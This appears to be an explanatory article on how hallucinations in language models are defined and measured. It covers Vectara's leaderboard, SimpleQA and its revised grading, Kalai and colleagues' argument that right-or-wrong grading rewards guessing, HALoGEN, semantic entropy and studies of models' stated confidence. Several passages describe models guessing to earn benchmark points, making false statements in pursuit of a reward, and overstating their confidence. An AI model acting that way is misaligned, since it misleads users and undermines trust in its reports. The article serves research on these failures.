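Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a ranking of language models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations. A new version from late 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara instructs each model to use only the information in the passage, adding "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Its own classifier then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

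Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, Google's most capable model at the time, was at 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. These rates exclude articles that a model declines to summarize.

Vectara describes the ranking as a measure of "factually incorrect information", but the prompt also forbids true additions, and the published method makes no exception for them. A summary that added that Calais is in France would count as a hallucination if the classifier flagged it. The prompt also forbids inference, whereas Maynez and colleagues accepted anything a reader could infer from the article. More capable models may score badly partly because they draw such inferences, but the published rates do not separate these from false statements.

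Vectara produces a second ranking that uses a language model, FaithJudge, as the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge and reports that both classifiers and language-model judges still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that a model works from documents retrieved for the request.) FaithJudge receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people, and it assesses answers to questions and descriptions of data as well as summaries. It judges faithfulness to the supplied text, but its treatment of true additions depends on how the human labellers treated them.

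The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from 6.3 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, with GPT-4.1 at 11.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 16.1 percent. These are far below the 73 to 79 percent of the 2020 systems, but those systems were trained on reference summaries with many additions, and human annotators looked for even a single unsupported word.

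## Language models that answer factual questions wrongly

Researchers call a question closed-book if a language model has to answer it without a document or access to the web. An example is asking who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Because the model is given no source, researchers check its answer against the facts, which in practice means a short answer that somebody has looked up. In this setting, a hallucination is a false claim, whether or not any document supports it.

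A language model can also answer "I don't know", which conventional translation and captioning systems cannot do. Such an abstention is neither a right answer nor a hallucination, and published hallucination rates differ widely depending on how abstentions are counted.

### How SimpleQA grades answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of 4,326 short factual questions. Annotators had to write questions with a single answer that would not change over time. They could not ask "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", for example, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be correct, so they had to ask for the city or the company. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the researchers dropped any question on which the two disagreed. They also kept only questions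 that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had answered wrongly. Error rates on SimpleQA are therefore probably well above those on everyday questions.

A language model compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it one of three grades. One question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst.

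| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives the whole reference answer and contradicts none of it | Wout Weghorst |
| Incorrect | Contradicts the reference, even tentatively | Weghorst, and perhaps Virgil van Dijk too |
| Not attempted | Does not give the whole reference answer, but does not contradict it | Advice to look it up on the internet |

A false claim counts as false here even if the model hedges it. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to take hedging into account, which would require a different rule.

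The reference answers are also imperfect. After a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions, the researchers concluded that about 3 percent of the questions were faulty. One asked for the year in which an exhibition showed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but there were two such years. A model that gave the other year would be counted as hallucinating even though its answer was correct.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) reported further problems with the original collection. It contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that is bad at these loses almost 3 percent of its score. The researchers removed near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions whose web sources restrict how AI companies use their pages. They also corrected answers. These changes made the test easier, so they compensated by keeping only the 1,000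 hardest remaining questions.

Haas and colleagues also changed the grading. The original instructions required a number to be right to the last significant figure. The reference answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, so a model that answered 8,333 was marked wrong. Haas and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so 8,333 now counts as correct. They also grade a response as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one, so a model cannot gain by listing every answer that might be right.

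Under the revised rules, only the part of the response that answers the question counts towards the grade. Asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until 27 May 1950, a year later than the question implies. This addition does not affect the grade. If the question has the dates right, the response would be a hallucination under the definition of Liu and colleagues, in which one false claim is enough.

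Small differences in the grading instructions matter most for incomplete answers. Haas and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to name Barack Obama's two daughters and replies that one is Malia but it is unsure about the other. They class this answer as not attempted. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, uses SimpleQA with instructions that list "incomplete" among the reasons for marking an answer incorrect, so the same reply could count as an error there. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) keeps the original grades.

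*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes another closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, which uses only questions whose answers Wikipedia explicitly supports. These facts were probably in the model's training text, so a wrong answer is more likely to come from a failure of recall than from a gap in that text.

### Three rates from the same answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It answers 40 correctly and 30 incorrectly, and declines the other 30. Its hallucination rate could be any of three numbers, depending on how the rate is defined.

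OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* reports an "error rate" for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, which is the proportion of all questions that a model answers wrongly. Wei and colleagues also report this proportion, but they add "correct given attempted", the percentage of correct answers among the questions that the model did not decline. Subtracting it from 100 percent gives the percentage of attempted answers that are wrong. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, uses a "hallucination rate" in its test *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

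| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Rate | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30/100 | 30% | OpenAI |
| Questions attempted | 30/70 | 43% | Wei and colleagues; Haas and colleagues |
| Questions not answered correctly | 30/60 | 50% | Artificial Analysis |

The first rate is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions receives a false answer. The 43 percent is the relevant rate for a user who already has an answer and is deciding whether to believe it. The 50 percent describes how the model behaves when it does not have the right answer, and is the only one of the three rates that does not depend on how much the model knows.

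The choice makes a large difference for real models. The percentages below come from the SimpleQA Verified results of Haas and colleagues, except those for wrong answers, which are calculated from their figures for accuracy and attempts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 46 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46 | 89 |
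| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 44 | 98 |

Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 were about equally likely to be wrong when they answered a question. But GPT-5 attempted nearly three times as many questions, so it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, and its hallucination rate by Artificial Analysis' definition would be more than four times as high.

Which of two models hallucinates more can depend on whether the rate is measured over all questions or only those attempted. In the original 2024 results, Claude 3 Haiku got 5 percent of the questions right and 20 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. GPT-4o got 38 percent right and 61 percent wrong. GPT-4o hallucinated three times as often over all questions, but Claude 3 Haiku was wrong on 79 percent of the questions it attempted, compared with 62 percent for GPT-4o.

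Accuracy alone does not show how often a model answers wrongly, because a model can also decline to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24 percent of questions correctly, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly. But o4-mini answered 75 percent wrongly and declined 1 percent, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26 percent wrongly and declined 52 percent.

Wei and colleagues wanted a single score that would reward both knowledge and caution, so they took the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. This F-score simplifies to 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions). The imaginary model, which attempts 70 of 100 questions and gets 40 right, scores 80/170, or 47 percent. If it also guesses on the 30 questions it had declined and gets nine of them right, its F-score rises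 to 98/200, or 49 percent, even though it gives 21 more false answers.

Wei and colleagues pointed out a loophole of this kind themselves and thanked their colleague Adam Kalai for noticing it. To avoid it, they suggested giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p* for a wrong answer, but the difficulty is that someone has to choose *p*.

### Why training produces plausible falsehoods

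In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) later defined hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and explained them in general partly by the reward for guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They divide all plausible strings of text into a set *V* of valid ones, including "I don't know", and a set *E* of errors. They show that a model should still produce some errors even if its training text contains none.

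To do this they compare writing with a yes-or-no test. Half of the examples in the test come from the training text, the other half are errors picked at random, and the task is to tell which are valid. Any language model can take the test. Its answer is "valid" if it gives a string a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The result is an inequality:

(rate of generated errors) ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

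The last term, *δ*, measures calibration as the difference between the proportion of training examples above the threshold and the proportion of the model's own output above it.

The inequality follows from the two mistakes a model can make on the test. If it accepts a false string, it gives that string a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will sometimes generate it. If it rejects valid strings that make up a large share of the training text, a similar share of its own output, give or take *δ*, must consist of strings below the threshold. Valid strings can account for only a little of that output, because they are few and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because each mistake concerns only half of the test.

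Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a model can do no better than chance at recognizing the right date. Its error rate on the test is close to 1/2, so by the inequality, its rate of generated errors is close to 1. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate the training text poorly, because people there usually state the date.

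Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small after pretraining. If it were not, simply scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down could improve the imitation, and training is designed to make improvements of this kind. In published results for GPT-4, the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but less so after further training.

### Facts that appear only once

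Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from a model's training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species seen only once. The chance that the next bird will be of a new species is then about 20 percent. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once is an estimate of the chance that a new question will be about a fact the model has never seen.

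The researchers conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. They define this singleton rate as a percentage of statements, not people. If 20 people's birthdays each appear once and eight people's birthdays each appear ten times, there are 100 statements and the singleton rate is 20 percent, though 20 of the 28 people are singletons. The argument does not imply that the model gets those 20 birthdays wrong, and it may have learned them all. Singletons matter because they indicate how many other people's birthdays are missing from the training data.

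The exact theorem also guarantees a lower minimum hallucination rate than the singleton rate itself. With *N* training examples, it subtracts *δ*, a small term for the number of possible answers, and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*. For a perfectly calibrated model and a singleton rate of 20 percent, the guaranteed minimum is about 8 percent with a million examples and about 18 percent with 100 million. The researchers also show that a well-calibrated model can have a hallucination rate only slightly above the singleton rate, so the estimate cannot be far off for facts of this kind.

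It applies only to facts that follow no pattern. The number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is not such a fact, since anyone who can spell the word can count them. In ten trials DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in pieces such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than as single letters.

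They call the wrong count "intrinsic" because it contradicts the user's prompt, and they call output "extrinsic" when it contradicts the training data or the world. Under the older definition from Maynez and colleagues, a correct birthday would also be extrinsic if the prompt did not contain it.

### The reward for guessing

Developers train a model further after pretraining, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that some false answers persist because common benchmarks reward guessing. If a benchmark gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but "I don't know" might still score below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

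They propose writing a confidence threshold *t* into the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. At a threshold of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this threshold, which does not agree with its own formula.) A model that is 60 percent confident can expect

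0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

points from answering, so it should abstain and take 0. At 80 percent confidence, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and it should answer. Under right-or-wrong grading it should answer in both cases.

This is the penalty that Wei and colleagues had described, with a reason added for choosing its size. Their example of *p* = 9 corresponds to a threshold of 0.9. The index that Artificial Analysis (2025) uses for its test deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. A guess made at 60 percent confidence gains 0.2 points on average under that rule, but loses 0.6 when the threshold is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold because no single level of caution is best for every threshold. They also want it in the benchmarks that developers already care about, since they doubt that one more hallucination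 test would change much.

The rule works only as well as the model can judge how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked several models to state a percentage confidence with each answer, the stated confidence rose with accuracy but was consistently too high. Under the rule, a model that claims 80 percent confidence but is right 60 percent of the time would answer and lose 0.6 points on average.

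### Objections and replies

A system that combined a calculator with a database of questions and answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues use this example to refute the claim, made by several writers, that language models can never stop hallucinating, though few people would want to use such a system. The theorem shows that a model that makes no errors cannot also be a calibrated imitation of its training text.

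*Innovation* (2026) examines the framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, on which the 2025 paper builds. That framework defines a fact as a statement that the distribution of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper separates validity from the training text, so a new true statement can be valid. It also notes that many people define hallucinations as statements without a basis in the training data, and that its lower bound covers those too. This holds because the paper assumes error-free training data, in which no falsehood can have a basis. With real text, a true statement may have no basis in the training data, and a plausible falsehood may have one, as when a model repeats a conspiracy theory it was trained on.

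The claim about grading is harder to assess. The mathematics shows that guessing earns more points, but not how strongly developers train their models to earn them. The results of Haas and colleagues suggest that developers have some freedom. GPT-5 declined about 5 percent of the questions, while its smaller versions, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, declined 60 and 58 percent, even though all three came from one company that faced the same public rankings. Grading may well encourage guessing, but other factors must also affect how often a model guesses.

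Kalai and colleagues acknowledge other limits of their analysis. Their examples each have one short answer. They count a whole biography as an error if it contains a single falsehood, though they concede that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Their analysis also leaves out what a user meant but did not say. Someone who asks about phones and means landlines may get an answer that is true of mobile phones, and the mistake cannot be detected from the prompt and response alone.

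Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in May 2026, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The title refers to the grading rather than the statistics. The summary describes hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods". The researchers had also called them overconfident in 2025, but in the theorem, an error counts the same however confidently the model words it.

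### Errors sorted by what the training text contained

The argument about singletons concerns facts that a model has never seen. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, searched the training text for hallucinated facts and found that many errors do not fit that description. They collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models from 2023 and 2024 to prompts in nine tasks, including biographies, programming and summaries. A program split each response into single facts and checked them against a reference suited to the task. *HALoGEN* defines a hallucination as a fact that disagrees with established knowledge or with the context in the prompt. For summaries, it also counts true additions that the article does not support.

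They sorted errors into three types:

- Type A: the training text contained the correct fact.
- Type B: the training text contained the incorrect fact, or contained it in a context where it meant something else.
- Type C: the training text contained neither, and the model overgeneralized.

An error can belong to both A and B. For example, if the training text includes news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that say he was born in Kenya, a model that answers "Kenya" makes an error of both kinds.

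Which type is common depends on the task. When models wrote Python programs, they sometimes imported software packages that were not in the official index. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta, produced 29 such names, and 21 of them occurred in C4, a large collection of web text. Ravichander and colleagues class these as Type B. The documents containing the names may have been correct, because some names belonged to a file in the programmer's own project, some to packages no longer in use, and some to programs in other languages. One of the names Llama-3-70B produced was "yourapp", which looks like a placeholder for readers to replace.

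In another task, the researchers asked models about meetings that cannot have happened, such as one between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. When a model described such a meeting, the two names had seldom appeared together in a document in its training text, so Type B errors were rare. The researchers counted an error as Type A if the training text gave both people's dates of birth and death. This stretches the definition, because a reader could infer from the dates that no meeting took place, but the text need not state that conclusion.

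Questions about American senators gave the clearest cases of Type A. Models often named the wrong university although C4 contained the correct one. Kalai and colleagues' result is only a lower bound, so it leaves room for such errors, but it does not explain them. The study did not establish how often each fact had appeared, and a university mentioned once may be harder to recall than one mentioned a thousand times. (A model may also give a fact correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next.)

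Sorting the errors requires searching the model's training text, which most companies do not publish. Of the eight models in the programming study, only OLMo came with public training data. The researchers searched C4 in place of the Llama models' training text, and another public collection in place of the text used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If a fact was in the real training text but is missing from the substitute, a Type A error will look like Type C. Finding a false statement in the text also does not prove that it caused the model's error.

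*HALoGEN* calculates its hallucination score as the average share of unsupported facts in a response, leaving out prompts that the model declines. GPT-4 refused to describe practically all of the impossible meetings, but its hallucination score for that task is 100 percent because refusals do not count and any description of such a meeting is a hallucination. GPT-4 also has a utility score of 100 percent on that task, a separate measure that gives credit for refusing when a model should.

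The researchers also examined 100 hallucinated statements in summaries from the better models, and found that 83 percent misrepresented the article and 17 percent added something to it. In the 2020 study of BBC articles, additions had been far more common than misrepresentations. Newer models explain only part of this difference, because the articles here came from CNN and the Daily Mail, where copying works better.

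### Rates in October 2026

Artificial Analysis' test covers expert knowledge in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. Version 1.1, from October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 percent of the questions it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon followed with 11 percent and had the highest net score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68 percent, and had a net score of 46.

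If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as in the first version, Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about 22 percent of all questions, roughly a quarter of those it attempted and more than two thirds of those it did not get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the published figures imply that about 59 percent of its answers were right and 5 percent wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but was much more likely to attempt questions it could not answer correctly. Argon's rate also came with lower accuracy, which cannot have been much above 48 percent because its net score was outside the top three and so no higher than 46. It must have declined or only partly answered about half of the questions or more.

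A model can have a low rate by this definition even if it answers few questions correctly. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1 percent. By contrast, GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than its competitors on this test but also gave wrong answers more often and declined to answer less often, according to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, an article from spring 2026.

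All these figures measure what models can recall, and they change drastically when models can search the web. Haas and colleagues report that models with access to tools such as search answered SimpleQA Verified almost perfectly, while the best model without tools got 55 percent right. They therefore recommend the test only for measuring recall. Results without search poorly predict how often a product that searches the web will give users wrong answers about short, well-documented facts.

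Language models that can search still have an incentive to guess, as Kalai and colleagues point out. When a search finds no clear answer, a benchmark with right-or-wrong grading still rewards the model for making one up. Search also gives the model a source again, so a true answer can still misreport the page it cites.

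## Whether a hallucination has to be confident

Facebook's 2021 announcement included confidence in its definition of "hallucinate", and Kalai and colleagues also describe hallucinations as confident. Yet Guerreiro and colleagues found that a translation model tends to have low confidence when it hallucinates. These descriptions are compatible because "confidence" can mean an assertive tone, a high probability that the model assigns to its output, or giving the same answer every time.

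Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and it replies, "The capital of Australia is Sydney." The tone is assertive, but the model may have given "Sydney" a probability of only 50 percent, with 30 percent for "Canberra" and 20 percent for "Melbourne". If the user repeats the question and the model samples from these probabilities, it will name a different city about half the time. With the temperature near zero, it will say Sydney every time because Sydney has the highest probability, even though that is still only 50 percent. A model that gave Sydney 99 percent could also write "It may be Sydney" if its instructions called for a modest tone.

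### Measuring how much the answers vary

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, looked for questions that a model answers arbitrarily. Simply counting different answers would not work, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. They therefore measured the variation in meaning:

1. Sample ten answers to the question at a temperature of 1.
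2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability *P*(*c*) of each group *c* by adding up the probabilities of the answers in it, then rescale so that the groups sum to 1.
4. Calculate the semantic entropy, −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*).

Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, so there is also a version that uses each group's share of the samples. If five of the ten answers are Sydney, three Canberra and two Melbourne, the semantic entropy is

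−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, however differently the model words them, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. The score applies to the question as a whole, so the three correct answers in this example get the same 1.03 as the seven wrong ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google search queries and school arithmetic. They used 400 test questions of each kind and withheld any passages that came with the questions, because the models made too few errors when given the passages. For each question they also sampled one answer at a low temperature and checked whether it was correct.

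They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question type, semantic entropy scored 0.790, compared with 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

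The method sometimes groups answers wrongly. In one case, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in some samples and 1 October 1998 in others. The exact date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and predicted an arbitrary error, although the two answers agreed.

Longer texts need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then sampled new answers. Semantic entropy again predicted false claims better than asking the model about them did.

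### Errors that change and errors that repeat

The title of the *Nature* paper refers to hallucinations, but Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only a subset, which they call confabulations. These are fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", where "arbitrary" means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When they asked a model for the target of the drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D.

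If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may give that answer in all ten samples. The semantic entropy is then 0, and the answer is not a confabulation. *HALoGEN* would still count it as a hallucination, of the type in which the false claim appears in the training text. Farquhar and colleagues also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and false statements that a model makes in pursuit of a reward. They argue that these errors look like confabulations but have different causes, so grouping them together does not help to fix them.

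Their experiment does not establish how many errors belong to each class. They counted every wrong answer, including those a model would repeat every time, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound for detecting confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a main category of error, because methods that can detect other errors did worse overall. This is weaker evidence, since those methods may be worse at detecting errors of any kind.

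Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the excluded errors. They took a model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. If the answer was wrong and all 16 meant the same, they called it a self-consistent error. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer errors that changed between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy misses, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

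The count depends on the temperature. Suppose a wrong one-word answer has a probability of 90 percent and the only alternative has 10 percent. At a temperature of 1, all 15 samples would give the wrong answer about 21 percent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the two probabilities before rescaling them, which raises that figure to 83 percent. Many of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would probably vary at least once under the settings in the *Nature* paper.

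In their tests, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that changed between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because a repeated error has about the lowest entropy possible. A classifier trained on the model's internal state did better, at 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

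Common misconceptions do not seem to explain most of these errors. A Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which one Qwen model made a self-consistent error. If both had learned the errors from the same popular myths, their errors would probably overlap more. However, the Llama model was five times as large and may have answered more of the questions correctly.

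### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, and so does *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, which adopts the term. But a model can also give a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated these cases by asking three small models each question six times. They treated a model as knowing the answer if all six of its answers were correct and as ignorant if none was, and they excluded the rest.

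They then repeated the questions that a model had answered correctly, but put different text before them. One version only asked for factual and precise answers. Llama-3.1-8B then changed its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox, and Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. Such errors occurred in 4 to 12 percent of these questions, depending on the model and the question collection. When three questions with wrong answers came first, the rate was 11 to 24 percent. The second result is less surprising, because these models were not trained as assistants, and a model that only continues text can be expected to follow three wrong answers with a fourth.

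Telling the model to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors on known questions, but at most 3.2 percent of those on unknown ones. Simhi and colleagues concluded that the two types of error need different remedies. Some of the difference in correction rates follows from how they chose the questions, since the model had already answered every known question correctly six times.

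These errors make it harder to say which answers are arbitrary. Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning of the answers varies when the random numbers change but the prompt does not. If Llama answers "Arctic fox" in every sample after the request for factual answers, the error is stable by that measure, even though the answer depends on a sentence that should make no difference. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that a similar method could also vary the wording of the question.

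In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) examined whether models make such errors with high certainty. They used two prompts, one written in the voice of a child who wants help with a school project and one about two students, Alice and Bob. They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors counted as certain under these thresholds.

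A threshold chosen this way will leave some errors above it unless the two groups separate perfectly, and the threshold need not be high. For the Mistral model with the child's prompt, the threshold was a probability of 0.5, and about 20 percent of the errors exceeded it. The version of Mistral trained to follow instructions gives stronger evidence, because about 20 percent of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more.

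Chance does not explain these errors either. The researchers listed the questions that produced high-certainty errors under each prompt, then divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. With certainty measured by token probability, the overlap was 18 to 36 percent, compared with 3 to 13 percent for random sets of errors of the same size.

It is less clear what the model is certain of. The second prompt says that Alice is the smarter student, Bob only needs to pass, and half marks are enough, so a high probability for a wrong answer may be a good prediction of what Bob would say. The child's prompt gives no such reason to expect mistakes, so its results are better evidence that a model can assign a high probability to a false answer when it can produce the true one.

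In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the term "delusion" for false outputs with abnormally high confidence. They treat delusions as a kind of hallucination, and report that they are harder to correct than other hallucinations, whether through further training or by asking the model to reconsider.

### When a name seems familiar

The three senses of confidence apply only when a model answers instead of declining. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They studied features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable concept.

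When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it had no record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. For Michael Jordan, features associated with known people and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Michael Batkin, the model named a sport for him too, in some cases chess.

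The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it declined without intervention.

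Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, presents declining to answer as the model's default behaviour. In the paper itself, Lindsey and colleagues were more cautious and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Strengthening the features for unknown names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity.

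If their account is right, recognizing a name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the particular fact. This would explain why the model named a paper at all, but would leave open how much probability it gave that title and whether it would have named a different one on a second attempt.

### What models report about their own confidence

Tone is hard to measure, so researchers often ask models to state their confidence as a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models reported 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones.

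The researchers asked the models to guess when a person of a given sex who had already reached a certain age would die. This task let them vary the difficulty without changing the subject. The models also estimated the probability that each guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which can be calculated from American life tables. For the one-year range, the models' estimates averaged 34.2 percent, while the true figure was 9.6 percent. Across all the ranges, the estimates averaged 53.5 percent for models designed to reason before answering, against a true figure of 54.2 percent, and 66.5 percent for the other models, against a true figure of 52.8 percent.

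ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, report that the most accurate of 15 leading models is not the best calibrated. Knowing more answers evidently does not guarantee that a model can state how reliable they are.

A model's stated confidence also differs from its token probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters usually report near-maximum confidence whether or not they are right, while the spread of their token probabilities distinguishes right answers from wrong ones much better. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model forms an internal estimate of confidence while it generates the answer, before anyone asks for a rating. That estimate contains information missing from the token probabilities.

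The wording of an answer also doesn't reliably show whether the model would give the same answer again. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) compared how decisively models worded their answers with how consistent the answers were across samples, and found that the two matched poorly. The models hedged only when prompts explicitly asked for uncertainty, and the effect was slight.

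### Confidence in the definition

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, propose counting an error as a hallucination only if the model delivers it "without appropriate qualification". They would treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis for the user to check.

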